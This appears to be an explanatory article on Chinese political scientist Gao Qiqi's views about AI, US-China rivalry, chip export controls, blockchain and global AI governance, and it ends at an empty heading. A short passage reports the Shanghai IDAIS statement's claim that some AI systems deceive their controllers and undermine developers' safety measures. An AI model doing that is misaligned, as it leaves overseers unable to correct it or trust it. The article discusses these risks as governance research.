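# Gao Qiqi on AI, great-power competition and the international order

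## Who is Gao Qiqi, and what has Gao written about AI and world politics?

Gao Qiqi (高奇琦, born 1981) is a Chinese political scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai who writes about how artificial intelligence affects relations between states. Gao writes mainly about the rivalry between the United States and China, asking who controls the technology, how that control affects the balance of military, economic and technological power among states, and what kind of international governance the two rivals could still agree on. Gao draws on political science and Marxist political economy, and publishes mostly in Chinese academic journals.

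Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Biden administration officials described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. Much of what Gao published in 2024 responds to that policy.

### Posts and advisory roles

Gao moved to Fudan between the middle of 2024 and July 2025, by which time Gao was signing documents as a Fudan professor. The author note to Gao's *从独占幻想到全球共享* ("From the fantasy of monopoly to global sharing", 2024) lists Gao as a professor in the School of Government at East China University of Political Science and Law, also in Shanghai, and dean of the university's Institute of Political Science. Gao's *论通用人工智能的新突破对世界政治经济的多重影响* (2024), an article on general-purpose AI and the world political economy, gives the same university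 as Gao's address. *全面推进依法治国与国家治理现代化研究* (2025), a Fudan University page on one of Gao's research projects, places Gao in the School of International Relations and Public Affairs, with international politics as the discipline.

That project, on the rule of law and the modernisation of state governance, ran from 2015 to 2018 and was about China's domestic institutions. A later project deals with the political conditions for building a "digital China", according to Fudan University's *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究* (2025). The National Social Science Fund, the main state funder of such research, funded both projects, and Gao credits the second grant in both 2024 articles.

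Gao's seat on the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee is the best evidence of access to government. The Dutch bookseller Donner carries an author note for Gao's book on AI governance and blockchain that describes Gao as "one of the eight members". The note also lists Gao as director of an institute for AI and big-data indices at East China, and as vice-chair of both a committee on cybersecurity strategy and law and the Shanghai American Society.

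China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up the expert committee in 2019 to advise on the ethics and governance of AI. Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired it. That June the committee issued eight principles for "responsible AI", which include fairness, privacy, controllability and open cooperation. In 2021 it added a longer set of ethical norms for people who develop, supply and use AI systems. Neither document carries penalties. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other central bodies wrote the government's binding rules for chatbots in 2023.

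The seat shows that officials counted Gao among a very small group of people worth consulting on AI, but it is much weaker evidence that Gao influenced decisions. It doesn't show that Gao drafted a particular principle, or that the officials who decide on chips, military AI or talks with the US government take Gao's advice. The author note is undated and was written before Gao moved to Fudan, so it is unclear whether Gao still holds the seat.

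In one case, the influence clearly runs from the leadership to Gao. In September 2023 Xi Jinping introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) for production that rests on advanced technology. Gao coined the term "singularity productive forces" (奇点生产力) for production that rests on the wide use of AI, and explains in a footnote that Xi's phrase is broader. In the article on general-purpose AI, Gao uses Xi's phrase. Chinese academics routinely adopt official phrases, and doing so reveals little about Gao's private views. But it is a good reason not to treat overlap between Gao's articles and official language as a sign that Gao shaped that language.

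### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Gao has also taken a public position on AI safety alongside foreign scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings where Chinese and Western researchers agree on a joint statement about the gravest risks from AI. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025.

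Gao signed the Shanghai statement. A third-party copy of the IDAIS website lists "Gao Qiqi 高奇琦" of Fudan among some thirty signatories, with Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell, Xue Lan and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. Gao's name is absent from the lists for Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and also from the lists IDAIS shows for those meetings on the site of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. A fifth dialogue took place in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders, so it is unclear from that account whether Gao was there.

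The Shanghai meeting was about AI systems that deceive the people who are supposed to control them. The signatories declared that some systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' safety measures. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring from developers, before and after release. They also wanted "global verifiable red lines", things AI must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They called for more research on systems that are safe by design. Afterwards the scientists took the statement to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies.

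Gao's signature on this document is surprising given Gao's journal articles. In the 2024 article on monopoly and sharing, Gao describes the dangers of AI as social and economic: mass unemployment, a small elite that owns the machines, and a world split into a rich half and a poor half. Gao does not discuss systems that escape human control. The signature adds that concern to Gao's record, though we cannot tell from a consensus text with thirty signatories how much weight each of them gives to each demand.

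### The basic concepts

Discussions of Gao's work often refer to the balance of power, a term from international relations. It matters because states watch relative strength more than absolute strength, so a technology that makes every country richer can still alarm a government if it makes a rival richer faster. Gao usually uses a somewhat broader term, *geju* (格局), roughly "configuration", which also covers the world economy's division of labour, including which countries design the machines and which supply cheap labour.

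A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. In a security dilemma over chips, the US government fears that China will put advanced chips to military use and restricts their sale. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold China back and invest heavily in domestic chips and models. American officials take the investment as proof that the threat was real and tighten the restrictions. This can escalate even if neither side wants a conflict. It can take the form of an AI arms race, in which states speed up military or general AI development for fear of falling behind.

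Gao explains American policy differently, tracing the restrictions to monopoly capital's wish to keep the most advanced means of production for itself and to an American fear of competition. Gao expects Western governments to present themselves as victims of an outside "demon" to make the restrictions look legitimate. In a security dilemma, reassurance can slow the spiral if each side can prove that its intentions are defensive. But if the motive is monopoly, reassurance from China would change very little, because fear of China was never the real reason for the restrictions. American officials give military uses of AI as their reason for the chip controls, but Gao sets that claim aside without examining it.

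Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to build, run and regulate key technologies without depending on a rival. The Chinese government's closest slogan is "self-reliance and strength in science and technology", and Gao treats such sovereignty as the precondition for everything else China might do with AI. Gao also sees obstacles in the Chinese state's tendency to pick one representative company in each field and support it. Gao argues that this avoids duplicated effort, but that most original ideas come from outside organised programmes and that a company with a guaranteed income from the state may stop paying attention to the market. Gao cites DeepMind, the British company that Google bought, and OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, as examples of the looser arrangements that repeatedly put the United States ahead.

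The last term is hard to translate because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers in AI policy usually use "safety" for preventing accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection from attackers and hostile states. A Chinese text on "AI *anquan*" may be about a model that deceives its developers, cyberattacks, or dependence on foreign chips. Translators have to choose one word or use both. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, led the release of voluntary pledges for AI companies, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). The Chinese title uses *anquan* once, and the official English title translates it as "Security and Safety".

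A network of Chinese institutions hosted that event. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the network the China AI Safety and Development Association and regard its creation as a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. In the network's Chinese name, "development" comes before *anquan*.

Only the context shows which meaning a writer intends. The IDAIS Venice statement uses *anquan* where the English version has "AI safety". In the article on monopoly and sharing, the word appears only in passing, in a line from Xi about coordinating development and *anquan* and in the name of China's Global Security Initiative. In both places the meaning is much closer to national security.

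### The writings

Gao's work on AI and world politics includes two theoretical articles from 2019. The first, 《全球善智与全球合智》, appeared in issue 7 of *World Economics and Politics* (世界经济与政治). It discusses the future of global AI governance and introduces two goals, *shanzhi* and *hezhi*, literally "good intelligence" and "joint intelligence". The second, 《人工智能、四次工业革命与国际政治经济格局》, appeared in issue 6 of *Contemporary World and Socialism* (当代世界与社会主义) and places AI in a sequence of four industrial revolutions, each with its own effect on the international order. Gao was still citing both in 2024, the first for the idea of *hezhi* and the second for the history of the information revolution. The book on AI governance and blockchain also dates from Gao's years at East China.

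"From the fantasy of monopoly to global sharing", published in issue 4 of 2024 of *Studies on Marxism* (马克思主义研究), combines theory with policy argument. Gao asks why the American government persists with technology restrictions that contradict the liberal principles the United States has long promoted and damage its standing abroad. Gao's answer is that American elites believe AI will let them produce what they need with a few scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs and a great many machines, so that they no longer need the rest of the world's labour. Gao considers this a fantasy because a closed bloc would lose foreign markets along with foreign workers and have nowhere to send the social conflict that automation creates. As a result, Gao argues, a general crisis of capitalism may well break out in the rich countries first. Gao recommends that China master the technology and share it with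 developing countries.

Gao builds this case almost entirely from other theorists. Gao takes the account of monopoly from Marx and Lenin, and the idea that capitalism postpones its crises by investing in the future and expanding abroad from the geographer David Harvey. An analogy from thermodynamics supports the claim that closed systems decay. The article gives no figures on trade, chips or employment, and its details about particular policies are sometimes imprecise. Gao writes that the US government's extended reading of the CHIPS and Science Act forbids American citizens to work for other countries' chip companies, and that this conflicts with the Bill of Rights. The limits on American staff in fact came from export-control rules that the Commerce Department issued in October 2022. Those rules require a licence for work that supports advanced chip production in China, and the Bill of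 Rights has no clause about foreign employers. The article is best read as an interpretation of American motives, since it offers little evidence for that interpretation.

The other 2024 article, on general-purpose AI, is closer to a forecast. It appeared in issue 3 of *International Review* (国际观察), a journal of Shanghai International Studies University. In the abstract, published in Chinese and English, Gao picks out three events in the current wave of AI: the victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the arrival of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Gao predicts that the US government will keep restricting access to its most advanced technology and will use an alliance of like-minded countries to protect its lead. Gao also predicts that it may use AI to manipulate political opinion and bring down other governments, and expects this to intensify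 conflict in the world. Finally, Gao claims that China and the United States had for some time reached an "asymmetric balance" in AI, which large general-purpose models will break.

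## How does Gao think AI changes the balance of power between states?

Gao expects AI to shift power towards the few states that can build the most advanced systems themselves, and away from states that rely on cheap labour for their place in the world economy. In the near term, Gao expects large models to break the "asymmetric balance" between China and the United States. The phrase implies that each country led in different areas, so neither led overall. Gao presumably expects the United States to gain from the break, because Gao has also predicted that the US government will defend a lead.

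### Four industrial revolutions

Gao's long-run argument rests on the history of four industrial revolutions set out in Gao's 2019 article. *计算政治学的方法论创新、议题拓展与共同体建设* (2026), an article about the new field of "computational political science", still uses this scheme. In it, Gao equates the fourth revolution with an "intelligence revolution" (智能革命), links representative democracy to the first and second, and asks whether this form of democracy will decline under the information technology of the third and the AI of the fourth.

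Steam power and mechanised textiles made Britain the leading industrial economy of the early nineteenth century. Germany and the United States overtook it with steel, chemicals and electricity. The United States then led in computing, while Western companies moved much of their manufacturing to East Asia. This history is fair evidence that changes in technology and in states' rank have gone together, but weaker evidence that technology caused the changes in rank, because two world wars and the size of the American market also helped the United States.

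Leading in a new industry may not be enough either. Japanese companies outsold American ones in memory chips in the 1980s, but Japan never became the leading power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise mainly by spreading a new technology through the whole economy, which takes many ordinary engineers. If Ding is right, a country with the best AI model could still fall behind a country whose factories and hospitals make better use of a slightly worse model.

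Gao thinks AI differs from earlier technology because it makes objects act. Gao described the steps leading to this in *区块链与智能革命的未来* ("Blockchain and the future of the intelligence revolution", 2019), an essay for *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School. The internet connected computers, the mobile internet connected phones, and the internet of things connects objects of every kind. Gao writes that AI then lets those objects process information and deal with one another without a person in between.

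Gao links this to international power through labour. In the earlier revolutions, the owners of machines still needed workers, and a poor country could enter world industry by supplying them cheaply, as China did after 1978. If machines do that work, the owners have less reason to go abroad for it, and poor countries lose that way of entering world industry. This forecast underlies Gao's fear of a world split into rich and poor halves. In Gao's account, poor countries keep one source of leverage, because rich countries still need somewhere to sell.

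### Technological sovereignty

Gao's remedy is for a country to control the technology it depends on. In the 2026 article, Gao calls digital sovereignty a new field of competition between states and considers countries whose companies cannot build large models independently. Such a country's government has to ask whose model its people are using and whether it can regulate that model effectively. This test is useful because a country can use a great deal of AI and still fail it.

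Gao extends the idea to "robot sovereignty", the possibility that partly autonomous AI agents will challenge the authority of states, or human autonomy itself. Gao writes that ChatGPT already shows features of consciousness to some extent, and cites a television interview with Geoffrey Hinton when predicting that AI may become conscious. The interview is weak evidence for that prediction, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because an agent that acts without permission is a problem for a government whether or not it is conscious.

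The *Study Times* essay applies the same thinking to blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers so that no single computer can secretly change it. Gao complained in 2019 that Western companies and associations had built the foundations, such as Bitcoin, Ethereum and the Hyperledger project, while Chinese companies mostly built applications on top. Given the trade dispute between China and the United States, Gao considered it vital for China to replace those foundations with its own.

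The worry that a foreign government could withhold technology makes more sense for chips than for blockchains, because published code is much harder to withhold. Bitcoin and Ethereum are open-source software, which anyone can copy and alter without permission, and in 2019 miners in China supplied most of the computing power behind Bitcoin. AI falls somewhere between the two, because a country can run a published model on its own servers but still needs chips to do so.

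Gao also treats technical standards as a source of power. A country that sets them gains "institutional discourse power" (制度性话语权), a say over the terms on which everyone else has to compete. Gao recommends that local governments and companies try out digital currencies, and that China use those trials to develop its standards. Gao believed that the United States was using the same method, citing Facebook's planned currency, Libra. But Libra was a private company's project, and its backers gave it up in 2022 after regulators, including American ones, resisted it.

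A country's companies may master a technology that its government does not. Gao discusses this problem in *国家数字能力* ("State digital capacity", 2023) and again in the 2026 article. Gao disputes the common view that governments grow stronger as they collect more data, arguing that internet platforms have far better technical staff and understand new technology far better than the state, which mostly reacts to what they do. The state can't simply take over, because it depends on innovative companies to reach the technological frontier, and those companies need capital. Gao would let them use capital as a tool, within the law, while the state prevents monopolies and builds up its own digital skills. Gao thinks that too much regulation and none at all both do harm, but does not say how a government would recognise the right amount.

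Two other Fudan scholars, Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), are more hopeful about countries that lack leading AI companies. Their article examines the rise of "sovereign AI" in the Global South, by which they mean state-led efforts to balance industrial growth against security risks at home and to gain autonomy and influence abroad. They conclude from the cases of Brazil and Indonesia that such efforts help, and they recommend that China support them by combining open-source models with local deployment. This partly answers Gao's question about whose model it is, because a government can inspect and regulate a model that runs on servers in its own territory, even if a foreign company trained it. The government will probably still depend on that company for the next version.

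### National and shared blockchains

Even if every state controls its own technology, states still need a way to deal with one another. Gao again proposes blockchain. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and the Blockchain Revolution* (2024), the English edition of Gao's book, uses Marx's terms to argue that AI changes the productive forces (the tools and labour that make things), while blockchain changes the relations of production (who controls those tools and on what terms). Blockchain therefore offers solutions to the privacy, security and fairness problems that AI creates.

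Gao insists that a blockchain has several centres, not none, as many enthusiasts say. This makes blockchain easier to reconcile with sovereignty, because each state could keep its own copy of a shared ledger and remain one of the centres. Chinese writers use the term "sovereign blockchain" (主权区块链) for a ledger under one state's law. In the 2026 article, Gao describes state digital currencies as a way for governments to absorb digital power that had developed outside them.

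Gao has some hope that smart contracts would bring some certainty to international relations. These are programs stored on a blockchain that carry out an agreed step once certain conditions are met. Two governments could write a payment and its conditions into such a program, and neither could then quietly go back on the deal. Gao also suggests that a global digital currency could give global governance legitimacy and an income.

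This could work for payments, because the thing exchanged is digital. It would do much less for an agreement about weapons or AI training, because the program acts only on what someone has entered in the ledger. Inspectors would still have to find out what each side was doing, since a blockchain preserves a false report as reliably as a true one. States can also stop taking part.

Gao may also overestimate how much a single state can do to a blockchain. The 2026 article suggests that the "Bit-nation" (比特国), an imagined virtual country built on Bitcoin, seems to collapse as governments tighten their rules. When the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners moved to the United States and Kazakhstan, and the network kept running.

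Chinese policy has also moved away from the hopes of 2019. Hu (2025), in *Paradoxical infrastructuring*, traces how AI took over blockchain's role in Chinese digital governance. Talk shifted from decentralisation and cryptographic trust to centralised data infrastructure, computing power and the authority of algorithms. This is awkward for Gao, who counted on blockchain to correct the problems that AI creates.

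### Does the rivalry have to end in separate systems?

Gao thinks the United States benefits from loose research arrangements and China from a state that can concentrate its effort. In 2019 Gao already saw "a certain advantage" for China in the intelligence revolution, even though the West controlled its foundations. Gao expects more conflict because of what American elites want, but does not present a final split as stable, because Gao thinks a closed American bloc would decay.

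The difficulty with Gao's advice to China is that if the US government withholds its technology and China replaces everything American with its own, the result is two separate systems, regardless of which side meant to be open. Gao's solution is for China to master the technology first and then share it with developing countries. Those countries would have to trust China to keep sharing it, which is the same kind of trust that Gao tells China not to place in the United States.

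Another Fudan scholar, Cai Cuihong (2025), makes a milder forecast in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"). The title refers to political scientist Graham Allison's theory that the rise of a new power and the fear it causes in the ruling power tend to lead to war. Cai argues that AI gives the two states more to compete over because it strengthens armies, economies and governments, but also ties them together through supply chains, common dangers and international research communities. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争), in which rivalry continues but is unlikely to become pure confrontation.

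The figures Cai collects also show what an asymmetric balance can look like. The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing power and China about 14 per cent. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. China holds some 60 per cent of the world's AI patents, though other inventors cite American ones far more often. American institutions released 40 notable models in 2024, while Chinese institutions released 15. Yet the gap between the two countries' models on major tests shrank from double digits in 2023 to almost nothing in 2024.

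That last figure counts against a simple reading of Gao's forecast. Large models did not give the United States a runaway lead in their first two years, and Chinese laboratories came close with far less computing power. But tests of this kind leave out a lot, including how many people can use a model and how quickly its developer can train the next one, which also depend on computing power.

Cai bases the case for restraint on the chip supply chain. American companies dominate chip design and design software, a Dutch company has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan and South Korea manufacture the most advanced chips. Mainland China is the largest market for them. Cai argues that a complete break would hurt both sides because no country can do everything alone.

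But Cai also cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who point out that a state that controls a key point in a network can use it to coerce the others. The United States and its allies control more than 90 per cent of the supply of high-end chipmaking equipment, by Cai's account, and the US government has used that position against China since 2022. So dependence did not prevent the controls and is the reason they work, though it may still limit how far they go. Each round of controls also gives Chinese companies a reason to find substitutes, as Huawei did with its Ascend AI chips, and every successful substitute reduces the dependence on which Cai's argument rests.

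Nvidia has publicly opposed the export controls because they reduce its sales in China and encourage Chinese competitors. This is a problem for Gao's explanation of American policy, because if monopoly capital were behind the controls, one would expect the largest American chip company to want them. Gao could reply that the controls serve American capital as a whole even though they hurt one company, but would then need evidence of who pressed for them and why.

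*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (2025), by Yujia He and Richard Heeks, offers some evidence on business interests. He and Heeks reviewed major policy documents and 62 academic publications that use the term "AI cold war", which they traced to a 2018 article in *Wired* magazine. Writers who accept the idea mainly argue that AI has both civilian and military uses, which leads officials to treat it as a matter of national security. Critics answer that the story exaggerates Chinese strength, much as American officials once imagined a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. They add that it suits defence contractors and that technology companies can use it to argue against regulation.

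This partly supports Gao. It suggests that American companies gain from fear of China, but through lighter rules at home rather than a worldwide monopoly. The claim of exaggeration is less convincing now, because some of the works that He and Heeks cite for it rely on counts of notable models (61 American and 15 Chinese) that predate the near-parity in test results that Cai reports.

Heeks and He also object that a story about two superpowers misrepresents where AI capability lies and overlooks the strategies of third countries. This objection applies to Gao too. He rejects the American version of the story and lists the "technology cold war" (科技冷战) among the ways science has become political, but his articles treat developing countries mostly as markets, sources of labour and recipients of Chinese technology, and seldom as governments with their own plans.

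### The export controls of late 2026

In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Both governments had moved to tighten their controls before the end of the year. This mixture of talks and restrictions is roughly what Cai's concept of symbiotic competition predicts.

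The American rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, expects that losing that access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

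The rule fits Gao's prediction of continued restrictions, though by 2024 these were fairly easy to predict. It also shows that Chinese developers still depended heavily on American chips four years after the first controls, and that the US government was willing to cut off one of their remaining means of access.

The evidence for Gao's explanation of American motives is mixed. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule would have limited chip exports to most countries, including many that are no threat to the United States, which looks rather like an attempt at monopoly. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The November 2026 rule targets computing power for Chinese companies, which is more consistent with a fear of China.

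China's draft export controls are harder to reconcile with Gao's picture, in which the United States restricts technology and China shares it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that month that the Chinese government had proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry promised that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

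The draft restricts the deployment of listed models abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. By Gao's own test of sovereignty, deployment is the better option for a developing country. A government whose citizens use a Chinese model over the internet can't inspect it or keep it running if the supplier withdraws it. A copy on local servers would give that government much more control. How easily Chinese companies can get licences for open models will therefore matter more to Gao's plan for sharing than the number of technologies on the list.

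## What does Gao think rivalry does to the prospects for AI safety governance?

Gao expects rivalry to make cooperation on AI harder, because he expects the US government to withhold technology from China and organise its allies to protect the American lead. He says much less about whether rivalry also makes developers careless. In his 2024 article on monopoly and sharing, he gives no mechanism by which competition would shorten safety tests or push a company to release a system too early.

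### What kind of race?

Gao writes about general AI and who gets to use it for production, and very little about weapons. He comes closest to treating AI as a weapon when he predicts that the United States will use it to manipulate politics abroad. The term "AI arms race" therefore fits his account only in its broad, non-military sense.

This leaves out a danger that worries many military analysts, which is that armed forces might cut testing short in order to deploy AI first. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that this could happen even though military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race.

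*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supplies the step that Gao leaves out. It presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of avoiding a disaster. Teams take more risks when they have more competitors and when they are more opposed to a rival winning. They also take more risks when they know how capable everyone is, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to drop its precautions.

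Gao expects Western governments to talk of an outside "demon". If they come to believe this talk, then according to the model they will accept more danger to stop the other side from winning. The result about knowledge gives reason to doubt that openness will calm the race. It suggests that inspectors should report on each side's safety measures but reveal as little as possible about how advanced its systems are.

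The evidence that competition reduces caution is mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of a Beijing-based safety organisation, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Competing companies therefore improve some precautions. The difference may be because customers and regulators notice misuse quickly, whereas an AI system's tendency to escape control may stay hidden until it causes serious harm.

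### A two-state example

A simple game, with illustrative numbers, shows when two rivals would hold back, though neither the game nor the numbers are Gao's. Two states each choose either to race or to show restraint, which means testing systems thoroughly and accepting the delay. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

If the Chinese government expects the US government to show restraint, racing gives China 4 and restraint gives it 3. If it expects the US government to race, racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it 1. Racing is better by 1 in either case, for the United States as well as China. Both therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by showing restraint. Trust doesn't help, because a government that is certain of the other's restraint still does better by racing.

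Now suppose that racing alone carries a risk of a serious accident, which cuts its value from 4 to 2.5. A state should now restrain itself if it expects its rival to do the same, since 3 is more than 2.5, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race, since 2 is more than 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust between the two states.

If *p* is the probability that the other state shows restraint, restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds, so a government that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to show restraint should still race.

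An accident that harms everyone may not lower that threshold. Suppose it takes 0.5 off what a state gets when its rival races, whether or not the state itself races. The threshold stays at two-thirds, because the state's own restraint doesn't protect it from its rival's accident. The threshold falls only if that restraint makes an accident less likely.

Two other changes to the game work differently. In one, inspectors catch racing states often enough that penalties lower the average payoff from racing by 1.5. In the other, a state that wins the race alone gives the loser 1.2 of its gains.

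| What one state gets | Basic game | Accident risk | Penalty for racing | Winner shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| It restrains and the other races | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the penalty or the sharing in place, restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does, so neither government has to trust the other to show restraint. But the penalty works only if somebody can detect racing and punish the state that does it, and the sharing works only if the winner keeps its promise once it no longer needs the loser's cooperation.

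Gao's main advice is that China should master the technology first, which in this game means racing. That is reasonable if he is right that the US government won't hold back, but it leaves both states with a payoff of 2. His plan to share the technology afterwards doesn't change the US government's calculation either, because he wants China to share it with developing countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which does nothing for an American official who fears losing to China.

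Smart contracts could in principle enforce a penalty, for instance by taking a deposit from both governments and withholding it from a violator, but inspectors would first have to find the violation. The Shanghai statement, which Gao signed, comes closest to providing for inspectors when it demands verifiable red lines. Those red lines would change the incentives if governments imposed a real penalty for crossing them.

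Gao's theory of American motives makes it more important to reduce the payoff from racing. If American elites want a monopoly for its own sake, racing alone might be worth 5 to them instead of 4. The risk of an accident would then have to lower that value by more than 2 before restraint became attractive, even to a US government that fully trusted China. So Gao has more reason than most to favour inspections and penalties over appeals to a common interest, yet his own proposals rely heavily on sharing and goodwill.

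### Shanzhi and hezhi

The first of the two goals in Gao's 2019 article on global AI governance is *shanzhi* (善智, "good intelligence"), which sounds exactly like 善治, the usual Chinese translation of "good governance". The political scientist Yu Keping popularised 善治 around 2000 and defined it as managing society to maximise the public interest, with government and citizens working together. Gao probably intended the echo, in which case *shanzhi* would mean AI that serves the public good. The article's title applies this goal to the whole world.

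*Hezhi* (合智), "joint intelligence", suggests that states and other actors should develop or govern AI together. These are readings of the two names, not Gao's definitions, but they show why he might want both. A single state could build beneficial AI, keep it to itself and describe its monopoly as good for everyone. American politicians who want democracies to stay ahead make a similar case. Joint governance would rule out such a monopoly. But governments could also cooperate on something harmful, such as tools for tracking dissidents, so cooperation needs a standard for which uses of the technology are acceptable.

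Rivalry is a bigger obstacle to *hezhi*. Two competing states can each build useful medical AI without agreeing on anything, but they can't govern AI jointly unless both accept limits. In the basic game above, a shared ideal wouldn't be enough to make them accept those limits.

It is less clear who would enforce either goal. In the book on AI and blockchain, Gao follows a chapter on the future of global AI governance with two that connect blockchain to global governance, which fits his hope that the technology could make agreements more dependable. According to the author note that Donner carries, he has also planned and promoted a State Participation Index in Global Governance, an attempt to measure how much states contribute. Such a ranking can embarrass a government that stays away, but a government can also take part in every meeting and keep racing.

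The United Nations could include the most countries in joint governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can bind a state. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but China and the United States both have a veto there, so it could not punish either country without that country's consent. Any limit on the two leading AI powers would therefore work only if both preferred to keep it.

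Gao's portrayal of China as sharing and the United States as withholding adds to the difficulty. American officials are unlikely to join an institution based on that view, and without them it could not address the rivalry that worries Gao.

### Which risks can rivals manage together?

Rivals have limited dangerous technology before. Under the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers and checked each other's compliance by satellite, so neither had to rely on the other's word. This precedent is encouraging for verifiable red lines on AI if AI is similar enough to missiles.

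Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025) that comparing AI to nuclear technology misleads people in two ways. People see that both technologies are disruptive but overlook how differently they work and affect the world. They also picture China and the United States as the two sides of a new Cold War, which oversimplifies international politics and ignores everyone else. Su and Jia want governance that suits AI's own characteristics and a realistic view of the competition between the two countries.

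Their first objection is strong once a developer has trained a model. A warhead needs scarce nuclear material, but a model is a file that people can copy, and the same file may help both a hospital and a hacker. Restraint also means giving up more when the technology has so many civilian uses. The comparison holds up better for training, because the largest models still need big clusters of chips, which inspectors can count. These clusters take up space and use a lot of electricity, and the chips come from few suppliers.

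The second objection applies to the two-state game as well as to Gao. Even if China and the United States restrained each other perfectly, a company in a third country could continue without restraint. Each state's payoff from restraint would then be less than 3, and both would have a reason to abandon it. An agreement between the two would at least need a way to deal with countries that buy large numbers of chips.

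Qi Haotian, of Peking University, asks where rival countries can cooperate on AI. His *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism", 2025) sorts relations between countries by how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Serious risks come mainly from military uses, critical infrastructure and sensitive data, while commercial and social services carry lower risks. Technical faults are usually easy to identify, unlike complex interactions and slow, indirect effects. Qi uses these two measures to derive four kinds of relationship: regulation and prevention, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious separation. He tests the scheme on cases that include military modernisation, nuclear risk, green industry and the competition over large language models.

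The idea fits what Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024, that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The danger of letting AI make that decision is extreme and easy to understand, and neither government gives up much by ruling it out. Agreeing to slow the development of general AI is much harder, because the economic benefits are large and experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

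Qi also points out that governments may judge the same risk differently, so some are less willing than others to cooperate or take precautions. Suppose that, in the game, the Chinese government believes racing alone is worth 2.5 because of accidents, but American officials still believe it is worth 4. The Americans will race whatever China does. If Chinese officials realise this, they should race too, even though they understand the danger. Joint research on accidents and loss of control could therefore help even if it didn't improve relations between the two governments.

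That makes Gao's signature on the Shanghai statement more important in practice than his articles suggest. When Chinese and Western scientists describe a danger in the same words, they make it easier for both governments to see the same payoffs. This shared description is only a first step, because officials may accept the danger and still expect the other side to race.

### The dialogue and the new organisation

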